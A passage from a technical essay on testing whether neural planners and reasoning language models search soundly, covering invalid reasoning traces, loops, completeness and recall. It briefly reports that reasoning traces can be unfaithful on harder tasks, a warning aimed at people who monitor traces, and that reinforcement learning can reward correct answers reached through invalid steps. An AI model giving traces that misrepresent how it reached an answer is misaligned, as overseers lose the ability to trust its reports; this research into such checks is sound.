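| The same mazes, with the traces swapped differently | 50.1% | 41.5% |
| Wilson mazes, 200,000 training steps | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| 50,000 mazes of Lehnert and colleagues' type | 47.0% | 23.4% |
| 500,000 mazes of Lehnert and colleagues' type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| 50,000 Wilson mazes, pretrained Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.0% |

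Swapped traces sometimes do far better and sometimes only half as well. The baseline is also unstable. The plans-only model scores 35.1 per cent on Wilson mazes in one of the paper's tables and 4.0 per cent in another, although the other two models' results are the same in both. The experiments establish that a small model can reach high accuracy with meaningless traces, but not that meaningless traces are better.

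The last row of the table comes from a test of whether the result carries over to language models already trained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on traces written as English sentences.

| Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| DFS | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
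| Drunkard | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Lehnert and colleagues' method | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues read this as preliminary support for their findings, because the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the untrained model, which solved about one per cent of the Wilson mazes. But training on plans alone worked as well as training on swapped traces, or better, on four of the five test sets, so the swapped traces seem to have added nothing. The content of the traces did matter in the larger model. Training on correct traces worked better than training on swapped ones on every set, by 23 percentage points on DFS mazes, and every correct plan on the first three sets also came with a valid trace.

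The researchers repeated the experiment with small models on Sokoban, testing them on puzzles whose plans were longer than the training average. Models trained only on plans solved 18.1 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 1.1 per cent for those trained with correct traces and 2.3 per cent for those trained with swapped traces. Both kinds of trace made performance worse, and the difference between them is too small to mean much.

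### What an invalid trace says about the network

If a correct plan follows an invalid trace, the text was not a faithful execution of the algorithm, so the classical guarantees do not apply. The invalid trace does not show what the network computed. The network may have found the route internally and written the trace only because it was trained to, or it may have relied on the trace and recovered from an error in a branch that the plan did not use.

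A valid trace doesn't settle the question either, because the plan may not depend on the trace. An experimenter could test this by changing one line of the trace before the model writes the plan. In the maze, if the model derives the plan from the trace, replacing (0,0) with (1,1) in the close line should switch the plan to the other route. The network's activations can also provide evidence.

Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the trace works as an addition to the prompt. On this account, adding certain text to a task makes a correct answer more likely, and training teaches the model to produce such text, which need not make sense to a person. This explanation fits the results with swapped traces, but so does almost any other in which extra text helps.

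The odd result on Drunkard mazes has another possible explanation. A model trained on correct traces can learn to copy its plan from the trace, so if the trace is wrong on an unfamiliar maze, the plan will be wrong too. A model trained on swapped traces can't learn to do this because its traces are unrelated to the plans, so it has to work from the maze itself. If that is right, the advantage of swapped traces on these mazes is evidence that the model trained on correct traces uses them. Editing the traces would test this too.

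### Reinforcement learning rewards the plan

Developers of reasoning models usually continue training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Valmeekam and colleagues applied one such method, GRPO, to models trained on Wilson mazes with different shares of swapped traces. GRPO samples several answers to each problem (here 16) and makes the better ones more likely.

| Swapped traces in training | Correct plans, before and after | Valid traces among those plans, before and after |
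|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

Plan accuracy rose in every case after reinforcement learning, and most in the model that ended with the fewest valid traces. The method reinforces whatever kind of trace tends to precede a correct plan, which meant valid traces when a quarter had been swapped and invalid ones when three quarters had. Among models trained only on correct traces, the share of error-free responses rose from 42.6 to 47.8 per cent for the Wilson model and fell from 39.7 to 32.8 per cent for the model trained on Lehnert and colleagues' type of maze. An evaluator therefore has to check the traces again after reinforcement learning, even if plan accuracy has improved.

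The fine-tuning that Lehnert and colleagues used to shorten their model's traces had a similar weakness. It selected outputs that were short and ended in an optimal plan, without checking that the steps in between were legal.

### Trace length and difficulty

Many people take a long trace as a sign that a model is working hard on a difficult problem. A\* traces make this testable, because the number of operations A\* needs measures exactly how hard a maze is for that algorithm. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained the same architecture on 500,000 Wilson mazes, and it solved 80 per cent of the test mazes. On these, the length of the model's traces roughly followed the length of the A\* traces.

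They then gave the model 100 grids with no walls, and it solved only five. In some of the easiest cases it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Empty grids are trivial for a person but unlike anything in the training data. Every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same f, so A\* encounters many more ties than it usually would in a maze with a single route.

The link between trace length and difficulty disappeared on mazes like those of Lehnert and colleagues. *Beyond Semantics* reports a correlation of 0.02 for unfamiliar mazes, indistinguishable from zero. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs.

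That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A model that reproduces A\* traces correctly must match their length, so the correlation on familiar mazes follows from its accuracy there. Models trained on Wilson mazes solve almost none of Lehnert and colleagues' type, so the zero correlation comes mostly from failed searches. Comparing lengths among solved mazes only would be more informative. The result is still a good reason not to use trace length to measure effort on unfamiliar problems.

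### The same question in school mathematics

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, found a different pattern. It used iGSM, a generator of school mathematics problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. In one example, a model has to find the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees per marsh and the organs in each manatee. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer lies between 0 and 22.

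The checker tests whether the trace defines each name before using it, takes the right inputs at each step, calculates correctly and ends with the requested quantity. In one example, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each marsh has 21 manatees. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands still gets the right number, but the checker rejects it for using the wrong quantity.

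The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on 4,096 new problems at each level. When the training traces were correct, 0.5 per cent of the correct answers at 15 operations had an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5 per cent at 20 operations and 31.6 per cent (750 of 2,376) at 23. Just over half of those 750 traces had no fault in format or arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the error. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since about 15 per cent of the true answers are zero and multiplying by zero can hide an earlier mistake.

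The choice of training traces made a large difference on longer problems.

| Training traces | Correct answers, up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

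Swapped traces gave worse results than no traces on familiar problems. On longer problems, they did about as badly as no traces, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15 per cent. The meaning of the trace clearly mattered here. The results for mazes may have been different because a maze plan lists every step of the route, so a model can do part of the work while writing the plan. An iGSM answer is a single number, so the model can write down intermediate results only in the trace.

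The scrambled traces complicate this, because mixing up the words in the first tenth of the sentences did no harm even though none of the resulting traces passed the checker. The scrambled block still contained all the names and values, and the remaining four fifths of the text was intact. An all-or-nothing check gives such a trace the same score as one from a different problem, even though the scrambled trace is nearly as useful to the model as a correct one and the trace from a different problem is useless.

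Puduppully and colleagues also examined a claim from the paper that introduced iGSM, that models plan, as shown by traces containing only the quantities needed for the answer. When the training traces included every quantity, only 40 per cent of the model's traces on problems with 15 operations were this minimal, compared with 99.9 per cent after standard training. The model had copied the pattern in its training data. The researchers then asked about a different quantity in the same problem, and more traces included unnecessary steps, mostly ones that led to the original answer. They conclude that minimality fails in this test, but more than 90 per cent of the correctly answered problems still had no unnecessary steps, so the models adapted to the new question in most cases.

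Puduppully and colleagues state that an invalid trace doesn't prove the absence of useful reasoning inside the model, and that their experiments don't measure whether a trace is a faithful record of that reasoning. They warn that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks may not be reliable on harder ones, even when nobody has given the model a reason to hide anything. The warning is meant for people who read the traces of language models to detect unwanted behaviour.

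### Models that flag their own illegal steps

Since *Stream of Search*, researchers have tried to teach models to act on their mistakes as well as record them. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt in which models learnt to correct wrong actions as they wrote. The models detected their mistakes but did not produce valid plans more often. Another method, Self-Backtracking, teaches a model to write a token that returns the search to an earlier state.

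Feng and colleagues train a model to detect errors and leave recovery to an outside program. The model finds paths in a fixed graph that it has to learn from examples. Half of the training examples are correct paths. The others start correctly, then follow an edge that doesn't exist, and end with an abort token. From these flawed examples, the model learns to predict only the abort token, so it is never trained to take the illegal step. In use, the outside program discards any attempt that contains the abort token and starts again from the original prompt.

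To detect an illegal step, the model must evaluate two nodes together. Suppose it gave each previous cell p a score f(p) and each current cell i a score g(i), and accepted a step whenever f(p) + g(i) exceeded a threshold. In the maze, it should accept (0,2) to (0,1) and (2,1) to (1,1), but reject (0,2) to (1,1) and (2,1) to (0,1). The two legal steps use the same four scores as the two illegal ones, so their combined totals are equal and no threshold can separate them. Feng and colleagues prove that a one-layer Transformer can solve the problem by looking up the current node among the neighbours of the previous one, using a number of internal units proportional to the number of nodes.

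On graphs with 300 nodes, the trained models gave the abort token an average probability of 99.7 per cent after the researchers inserted an illegal step. Across graphs of all sizes, 94 to 99 per cent of the aborts were justified, meaning that no valid path could follow. Restarting after an abort made the models more reliable on graphs, mazes and a number puzzle called Countdown.

If the detector were perfect and also checked both ends of the path, every path it accepted would be valid. A trained detector is nearly perfect on inserted errors, but a model's own errors may be harder to detect, because a model that has learned the graph incompletely can take an illegal step and fail to detect it for the same reason. An evaluator should therefore use a program with access to the graph to measure how many of the model's own illegal steps don't trigger an abort.

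## Testing for loops and repeated states

A run can consist entirely of legal steps and still never reach the goal. Suppose a policy leads an agent through the three-by-three maze from the start to (0,1) and then to (1,1). The goal, (1,0), is one move away, but the network gives (2,1) a slightly better score. The agent goes to (2,1), which is a dead end, and has to return to (1,1). The policy then makes the same choice again, so the agent moves between the two cells forever.

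### Why one repeat can be enough

If a policy is deterministic and has no memory, a repeated state proves that it has failed. Suppose a run visits states s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on, with sᵢ = sⱼ for some i < j. The policy takes the same action in both states, so sᵢ₊₁ = sⱼ₊₁, and the same holds for every later pair. If the run did not pass through a goal state between i and j, it never will. In the maze, four moves are enough to prove this, whereas stopping the agent after a thousand moves would not show whether it could have reached the goal with more.

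The proof fails if the policy picks its actions at random. If it moves from (1,1) to (2,1) with probability 0.9 and to the goal otherwise, it makes nine useless round trips on average and has a 12 per cent chance of making at least 20. The proof also fails if the network has a memory, because it can then choose a different action when it returns to the same state.

A\* avoids the loop because it has a closed list and an open list. A program that runs a policy can imitate the closed list with a visited-state check, which records every visited state and lets the policy choose only among unvisited successors. In the maze, this check stops the loop, but the agent still doesn't reach the goal. It gets stuck in (2,1) with no unvisited neighbour, and it has no open list from which to take the goal. Since the check is ordinary code, the absence of loops in such a system isn't evidence that the network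 learned to avoid them. An evaluator can test this by also running the network without the check.

### Measuring repeats

The table defines four measures and applies them to the shuttling agent, stopped after ten moves.

| Measure | Definition | Maze agent |
|---|---|---|
| First repeat | number of the first move that leads to a state already visited | 4 |
| Cycle length | moves between the two visits | 2 |
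| Share of repeats | share of visits (in a search, expansions) that are not the first to that state | 7 of 11 |
| Failures ending in a cycle | share of failed runs that go round the same states until they stop | 1 of 1 |

The share of repeats depends on when the evaluator stops the run. After 100 moves, 97 of the 101 states would be repeats, so this share is comparable only between runs with the same move limit.

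All four measures require comparing whole states. A Sokoban worker who returns to a square after pushing a box is in a new state, because the box has moved. In Visitall, where an agent must visit every cell of a grid, the state includes the cells visited so far, so crossing an old cell on the way to a new one does not repeat a state.

Some true repeats are legitimate, such as reopening a state after finding a path to it with a lower g. A count of wasted expansions should therefore exclude these. Iterative deepening A\* also re-expands states by design, because it runs depth-first search repeatedly with a rising limit on f and keeps no closed list, to save memory.

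A valid plan can also revisit a state. The route (0,2), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (1,1), (1,0) reaches the goal, and a validator should accept it. Removing the detour to (2,1) leaves a valid plan with 3 moves instead of 5, because the moves available from (1,1) do not depend on how the agent got there. If every action has a positive cost, a repeated state therefore proves that a plan is not optimal, but it is not evidence against soundness.

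### Policies with and without a visited-state check

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, tested the same policies with and without a check for visited states. They trained a graph neural network for each domain to estimate the distance from a state to the goal, and the policy moved to the successor with the lowest estimate. The check limited the policy to successors it had not visited, and the run failed if there were none. Each run had a limit of 1,000 moves.

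| Domain | Instances | Solved with the check | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, Delivery, Gripper and Miconic | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| Visitall | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Spanner, in a version without dead ends | 41 | 30 | 24 |
| Reward, collecting rewards on a grid | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Logistics | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 269 | 243 | 209 |

Of the 60 runs that failed without the check, 34 succeeded with it. In the first four domains, the check did not change coverage, and Ståhlberg and colleagues report that the plain policy never revisited a state there. A perfect score without the check is much better evidence about the networks than the same score with it.

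The 17 successes in Logistics depended heavily on the check. On the 15 solved instances for which an optimal plan was available, the policy took 244 moves on average, compared with 25 for the optimal plan. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what the network can express. To know which city a package is in, the network must combine several facts (the package is in a truck, the truck is at a place, the place is in a city), which this type of network cannot do. When they added the combined facts to the state, the policy solved all 28 instances with the check but still only four without it. Reporting only the result with the check would suggest that the network had learnt the domain.

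An evaluator can use the estimates to detect a possible loop before it closes. A cycle returns the estimate to its starting value, so the estimate cannot fall on every move. A policy whose estimate falls on every move therefore never loops. In the maze, the estimate must stay level or rise on at least one of the two moves between (1,1) and (2,1). An evaluator can log the first move on which the estimate does not fall, although such a move does not always lead to a loop.

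Random choice is the other common remedy for loops. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) used a network that assigns a probability to each successor state. They ran each policy twice, for up to 10,000 moves each time, once sampling from these probabilities and once taking the most likely unvisited successor. They also compared two training methods, one that learns from a single sampled move at a time and one that learns from all possible moves.

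| Domain | Instances | One sampled move: random choice | One sampled move: visited-state check | All moves: random choice | All moves: visited-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 22 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| Grid, fetching keys and opening doors | 14 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Reward | 15 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| All ten domains | 220 | 179 | 192 | 173 | 193 |

The check helps overall but cuts coverage in Reward by more than half after the first kind of training. A likely reason, as in the maze, is that the agent can't re-enter any cell it has crossed since the last reward, so it can trap itself where a random policy could walk back out. The success in Logistics is also less impressive than it seems, since the plans averaged 1,589 moves when about 21 would have been enough. With plans that long, the check was probably doing much of the searching.

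A control experiment can show how much of a policy's success comes from the program that handles repeated states rather than from the network. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) tested a policy on domains it had not been trained on, with a program that picks another applicable action when the run returns to an earlier state. They then ran the same program with uniformly random choices in place of the network's.

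| Test set | Random choice | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Visitall, small instances | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Visitall, large instances | 6.0% | 68.0% |
| Miconic, small instances | 88.3% | 36.3% |
| Miconic, large instances | 1.1% | 19.0% |

On small Visitall instances, the trained policy's perfect coverage was only slightly better than that of random action selection, and on small Miconic instances the policy did worse than random. Coverage showed a clear benefit from the trained network only on the large instances. Plan length did distinguish the two on small Visitall instances, where random plans averaged 107 moves, the policy's 36 and a classical planner's 29. An untrained network is a poor substitute for the random control because it keeps preferring the same arbitrary actions, and it solved only 2.6 per cent of small Miconic instances.

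Even without such a check, a policy can achieve high coverage by wandering. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) describes a network that solved most instances of a vacuum-cleaning domain, although its robots acted "without clear intention" and reached goal states incidentally.

### The 8-puzzle study

Language models seldom meet the conditions of the proof, because they usually sample their output and can read what they have already written, though how much they can read depends on the test. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty square. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest need 31 moves. They drew 50 puzzles, ten from each of five difficulty levels, and gave them to four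 models that had no access to code or other tools.

They used three prompts. The zero-shot prompt gave only the rules and the answer format. The chain-of-thought prompt added three worked examples, and the Algorithm-of-Thought prompt presented the same examples as a search guided by the Manhattan distance. A program then played the model's moves one by one. An attempt ended when it solved the puzzle, or at the first of these failures:

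- an illegal move
- a board that had already occurred in the attempt
- a list of legal moves that stopped short of the goal
- a refusal or a request for clarification
- an answer with no readable list of moves
- no answer within 30 minutes or 64,000 tokens

After each failure, the researchers ran three separate follow-up trials, each with up to three more attempts from the last valid board. In one, they gave the model only that board, as a new puzzle. In another, they also told it what had gone wrong, and in the third, they added the length of the shortest solution.

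In a final condition, a move validator listed the legal moves and the model only had to choose one. The program made the move and prompted the model again, up to 50 times.

| Model | Best first attempt | Best with feedback | With the move validator | How most validator runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% | repeated board (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% | 50-move limit (68%) |
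| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% | repeated board (92%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | repeated board (86%) |

Most first attempts by Gemini and Llama ended with an illegal move, though Llama often gave no readable list of moves with the chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-5-mini often refused or asked for clarification when given either of the longer prompts. GPT-5-Thinking did best with the Algorithm-of-Thought prompt, both alone and with the fullest feedback. With that prompt and feedback, it solved 34 puzzles, averaging 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves per puzzle, when an average of 21 moves would have been enough.

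More feedback did not always help. Gemini and GPT-5-mini both reached 18 per cent when the only feedback was a restart from the last valid board. With the chain-of-thought prompt, both GPT-5 models did worse as the feedback became more detailed.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models have weak heuristics and fail to follow an explicit instruction not to repeat moves. The experiment supports the conclusion about heuristics better than the one about following the instruction.

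The program recorded a loop and ended the attempt at the first repeated board, even if the remaining moves would have solved the puzzle. The zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, however, accept any valid solution and do not forbid repeats. An attempt recorded as a loop can also contain a later error. One answer by GPT-5-Thinking moves tile 2 left and then straight back, which counts as a loop at the ninth move. Continuing from there leads to an illegal move at the fourteenth, so the attempt would have failed anyway. The program cleared its record of earlier boards at the start of each new attempt, so a model could return to those boards during the feedback trials without the program recording a loop.

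In the validator condition, the model saw the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, which it was told not to undo. It saw no earlier boards. On this puzzle, a player who never undoes the last move needs at least 12 moves to return to an earlier board, for instance by moving the empty square three times round a two-by-two block. Each recorded loop must therefore be either an immediate reversal, which the model could see and the prompt forbade, or a cycle of at least 12 moves, which the model could not detect. Llama, for example, moved tile 1 and then moved it back on the next turn. Schepanowski and Ling count both kinds of loop together, so the 100 per cent for GPT-5-Thinking doesn't show how often it undid its previous move.

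Either kind of repeat is evidence of weak move choice. A player who always made a move that shortened the true distance to the goal would never repeat a board, even without a memory. But the result is only weak evidence about whether these models can detect loops, because they had so little information to detect them with. Giving the model a list of all earlier boards would test that. The runs should also continue after a repeat, because a model that samples its answers may get out of a loop by itself.

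A model can avoid loops and still search badly. GPT-5-mini went 50 moves without repeating a state in 68 per cent of its runs but solved nothing. A player who moves at random undoes the previous move about 37 per cent of the time and would almost never go that long without a repeat. GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 legal moves on average but reduced the Manhattan distance by only about six.

The fall to zero is also less dramatic than it looks, because the validator prompt resembles the zero-shot prompt, with which GPT-5-Thinking had solved only about four of the 50 puzzles. The validator prompt also required a separate answer for every move, so the model could not write down a plan and follow it. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

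### Repeated attempts in the 24 Game

A reasoning model can read all its earlier attempts in its trace, which makes a repeat better evidence that nothing in the model works like a closed list. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) looked for such repeats in traces from several kinds of problem. They also give a formal model of a search that skips branches at random.

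Two of the paper's examples use the same 24 Game puzzle, with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. One solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, got 19, and later repeated that calculation more than once. It eventually found a solution, so the repeats only wasted time. QwQ-32B alternated between two unfinished expressions that had already used all four numbers and needed a fifth. It repeated this loop 90 times, until it ran out of tokens, and never gave an answer.

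Lu and colleagues call the first pattern state revisitation and the second an infinite self-loop. The evidence doesn't establish that the loop is infinite, because each repetition adds to the text the model is continuing, and the longer text might eventually have changed the outcome. For the user, 90 repetitions are as useless as no answer. The examples show that both patterns occur, but not how often.

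Counting repeated attempts requires a program that recognises equal attempts in different forms. Claude's trace also contains 12 + 13 + 2 − 8, the same sum in another order. Comparing the text would miss this, so the program should first sort the terms or reduce each attempt to the set of numbers still available. An evaluator also has to decide whether a model is retrying an expression or only referring back to it. It can be sensible to check a promising result twice or to list failed attempts before choosing a new one.

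### Sokoban agents that circle before acting

Some networks repeat board positions and then solve the puzzle. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small recurrent network, which carries internal values over from one move to the next, on levels with four boxes. The network's internal state differs even when the board is the same as it was two moves ago, so a repeated board does not prove that the agent is stuck.

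The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move lowers its reward. The researchers found 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most of the cycles began in the first five moves. They suspected that circling gives the network time to compute before it makes a push it cannot undo, and tested this in several ways.

1. They made the agent stand still for six steps at the start of each level while the network kept running. About 75 per cent of the early cycles disappeared. In a smaller version of the network, extra steps removed 60 per cent.
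2. Whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle of N moves, they made it stand still for N steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same route as before for 30 moves or more.
3. They used a simple decoder to read the planned box movements from the network's internal values. At the start of a cycle, these plans were less accurate than at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved about 60 per cent faster while the agent circled.
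4. They retrained the network with the option of standing still at a lower penalty than moving. Standing still replaced many of the circling moves, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

Extra computation therefore removes most of the circling but not all of it. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some remaining cycles may be accidental. The 75 per cent figure covers only cycles in the first five moves. They slightly overstate the retraining result when they call performance similar, because the share of levels solved fell from 70 to 60 per cent as the penalty for standing still shrank.

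The six extra steps also raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent, mostly by preventing early pushes that made a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that another agent of this type also solved more medium and hard levels when it had to wait for up to five steps before acting. A visited-state check would probably harm these agents, because it would forbid circling without giving the network the extra time that circling provides.

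The same agent also goes in circles until the time limit after a bad push has made a level unsolvable. A count of failures that end in a cycle would include these runs, even though the push caused the failure. To separate the two cases, an evaluator can run a complete classical planner from the state where the cycle begins. If the planner finds a plan, the loop caused the failure. A proof that no plan exists means that an earlier move had already made the level unsolvable.

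## Testing whether the model searches everywhere it must

Completeness is the hardest classical guarantee to test. A single invalid plan refutes soundness, and a validator can detect it, but a failure to find a plan is more ambiguous. If a system finds no plan for a solvable task in an hour, it may have skipped the branch containing the plan, or it may have needed more time. A success is even less informative, because the system may have ignored most of the state space.

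How a failed run ends can help show whether the search is complete. A search that stops by itself on a solvable task without finding a plan is incomplete. If it is still reaching new states when time runs out, it may be complete, and the evaluator can repeat it with a larger budget. But any budget may be too small. For example, the weighted A\* system that solved none of 1,000 24-puzzles has been proved complete. The tests below give clearer evidence because the evaluator knows in advance what a complete search would return.

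### Small state spaces

The 8-puzzle has 9! = 362,880 boards, and exactly half of them can reach the goal. A computer can list all of these in seconds, which allows a thorough test:

1. Run a breadth-first search from the goal. Because every move is reversible, this finds all 181,440 solvable boards and their distances from the goal.
2. Run the system on every solvable board, or on a random sample from each distance, with a generous budget.
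3. Validate the plans and list the boards for which the system returned none that was valid.

An evaluator can test a deterministic policy without memory by running it once on each position instead of running whole plans. Each run gives the policy's next move, which is an arrow from that position to another. Following the arrows backwards from the goal finds every position the policy can solve, and the policy fails on all the others. This gives an exact result for the 8-puzzle without any time limit, but larger puzzles have too many positions to check. Language models usually need too much compute to run on every position, and they sample their answers, so the same test can only estimate how often they fail.

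### A single hidden solution

When a task has many valid plans, a search can skip large regions and still find one. Instances with only one solution are a stricter test, because a search fails if it skips the region containing that solution. In the 24 Game, for example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 only as 8 / (3 − 8/3), although this puzzle is well known and a model may remember the answer without searching.

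A better test is to generate a maze without loops and run the model with the goal at each dead end in turn. The simulator should reveal the goal only when the model reaches it, since otherwise the model can trace the route back from the goal without searching. A complete search succeeds wherever the goal is. A model that always fails at the same few positions is skipping a region, while one whose failures change from run to run is leaving out branches more or less at random.

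Lu and colleagues describe a model that skipped part of a search because of a single mistake. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had to find the largest number in every run of five neighbouring numbers in a list of 30. There are 26 such runs, but the model counted 29 numbers in the list and stopped after 25 runs. It would have missed a solution at the end of the list, and a test that placed the solution elsewhere would not have exposed the mistake.

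### How skipped branches add up

Lu and colleagues also offer a formula for a search that skips branches at random. The search explores a binary tree of depth d, in which m of the 2ᵈ leaves are goals. If q is the probability of not skipping the required branch at a decision point, the probability of finding at least one goal is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

The term q^(d−1) is the chance of reaching a given goal, so the chance of missing it is 1 − q^(d−1). Raising this to the power m gives the chance of missing all m goals. The table uses q = 0.95. Its last column is calculated separately for eight goals that all lie below one node, which is three levels from the bottom. The search must reach that node to find any of them, so its chance of success is at most q^(d−4).

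| Depth | One goal | Eight goals, by the formula | Eight goals below one node, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 99.9999% | 95% |
| 10 | 63% | 99.97% | 74% |
| 20 | 38% | 98% | 44% |
| 40 | 14% | 69% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% | 0.7% |

The model skips one required branch in twenty, but with eight goals it looks perfect at depths 5 and 10. With a single goal, the weakness is obvious even at depth 5. Lu and colleagues warn that a benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions can hide this weakness.

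The formula assumes that the search misses each goal independently. This is roughly true if the routes to the goals separate near the root. If they separate over the first three levels, the chance at depth 40 is still about 68 per cent. But in many planning tasks, all plans share a long beginning, such as fetching the only key, and skipping one branch there makes the search miss every goal. The last column shows how much difference this makes.

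The chance of success also depends on how q is defined. Lu and colleagues describe a model that omits one of the two branches with probability 1 − q. If both branches are equally likely to be omitted, the branch that leads to a particular goal survives with probability 0.975 rather than 0.95. The chance of success then rises from 69 to 98 per cent at depth 40, and from 5 to 49 per cent at depth 100.

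The formula also allows the search more than d × 2ᵈ steps, which at depth 40 is about 44 trillion. No language model can write a trace that long, so at this depth a real model would run out of tokens long before skipped branches determined the result. The formula helps explain how a high score can collapse on deeper problems, but it can't predict at what depth a given model's score will collapse.

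### A definition of systematic exploration

Lu and colleagues call an exploration systematic if its trace, a sequence of states beginning at the start state, has three properties:

- **Validity:** each state is directly reachable from the one before it.
- **Effectiveness:** the trace contains at least one goal.
- **Necessity:** every state in the trace is necessary. A state is necessary if removing it, alone or together with any other states, always leaves a trace that is invalid or has fewer goals or dead ends. A dead end here is a state with no unexplored successor.

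Suppose an agent in the three-by-three maze walks from (0,2) to (0,1) and then (1,1), turns back to (0,1), and reaches the goal through (0,0). Every step is legal, but removing (1,1) and the return to (0,1) leaves a valid trace with the same goal and the same number of dead ends, so the exploration isn't systematic. A complete search may well make such detours, so necessity is stricter than completeness and concerns efficiency.

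The definition is also too weak to establish completeness, because it covers only a single run, while completeness is a property of the system on every task. An agent that walks straight to the goal through (0,0) meets all three conditions, even if it would never have tried another branch had that route been blocked.

It also excludes some good searches. On an unsolvable task, no trace contains a goal, so even a search that correctly explores every state fails the effectiveness condition. Breadth-first search often jumps from one branch to another, which violates the validity condition. An evaluator who wants to test completeness should drop the necessity condition, allow the search to return to waiting states, and count an exhaustive search as a success when no plan exists.

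### Asking for every solution

When a model has to list every solution, missing solutions reveal branches it skipped. The evaluator needs a reference list, which for planning tasks requires a limit on plan cost. The maze has two plans of cost 3 but infinitely many plans in all, because the agent can step back and forth any number of times. Katz and colleagues describe top-quality planning, in which a classical planner finds all plans up to a given cost. A program can compare the model's answer with this list and compute recall, the share of the true solutions that the model found. It should separately report precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct.

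Lu and colleagues used a similar test for their main measurement. Six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had to write out every distinct ordering of a list of numbers that could contain duplicates. The researchers ran the three smaller open models ten times each, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the other three models once each. The share of orderings that each model found eventually fell as the total number of orderings grew, and it fell sooner for the smaller models. The researchers used their other seven tasks, such as counting letters and the 24 Game, to illustrate particular errors.

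This result doesn't show whether the models skipped branches or ran out of space. Seven different numbers have 5,040 orderings, which contain 35,280 numbers in total, so the answer alone would exceed the token limit. The test is fair only when the full list fits comfortably within the limit. One run of each commercial model is also too few to estimate its failure rate. The decline is therefore good evidence that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could not list large sets of solutions in one answer, but it is weaker evidence about why.

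*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured recall on two problems: making timetables without conflicts, and finding all subsets of a set of numbers that add up to a given total. A program had listed every solution to each instance. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched on.

| Problem | Precision, one run | Recall, one run | Recall, 32 runs combined |
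|---|---|---|---|
| Timetables | 54.9% | 10.0% | 49.6% |
| Subset sums | 86.0% | 21.2% | 51.4% |

After each answer, the researchers asked the model how confident it was. On timetables, the model missed nine tenths of the solutions but was usually sure of its answer. The average gap between its stated confidence and its recall was 77 percentage points.

If every timetable had an independent 10 per cent chance of appearing in each run, 32 runs would find about 97 per cent of them, but the combined runs found half. Either the runs must be repeating many of the same solutions, or every run must do badly on some instances. In either case, more sampling is a slow way to make up for an incomplete search. Guan and colleagues also found that adding the sentence "Wait, there may be other solutions" improved the recall of models that reason only briefly, so some of the omissions came from stopping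 too early.

### Unsolvable boards

On an unsolvable task, the right answer is that no plan exists. The 8-puzzle provides 181,440 such boards, and a simple rule identifies them. Read the tiles row by row, ignoring the empty square, and count the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one. These pairs are called inversions. Suppose the goal is

```
1 2 3
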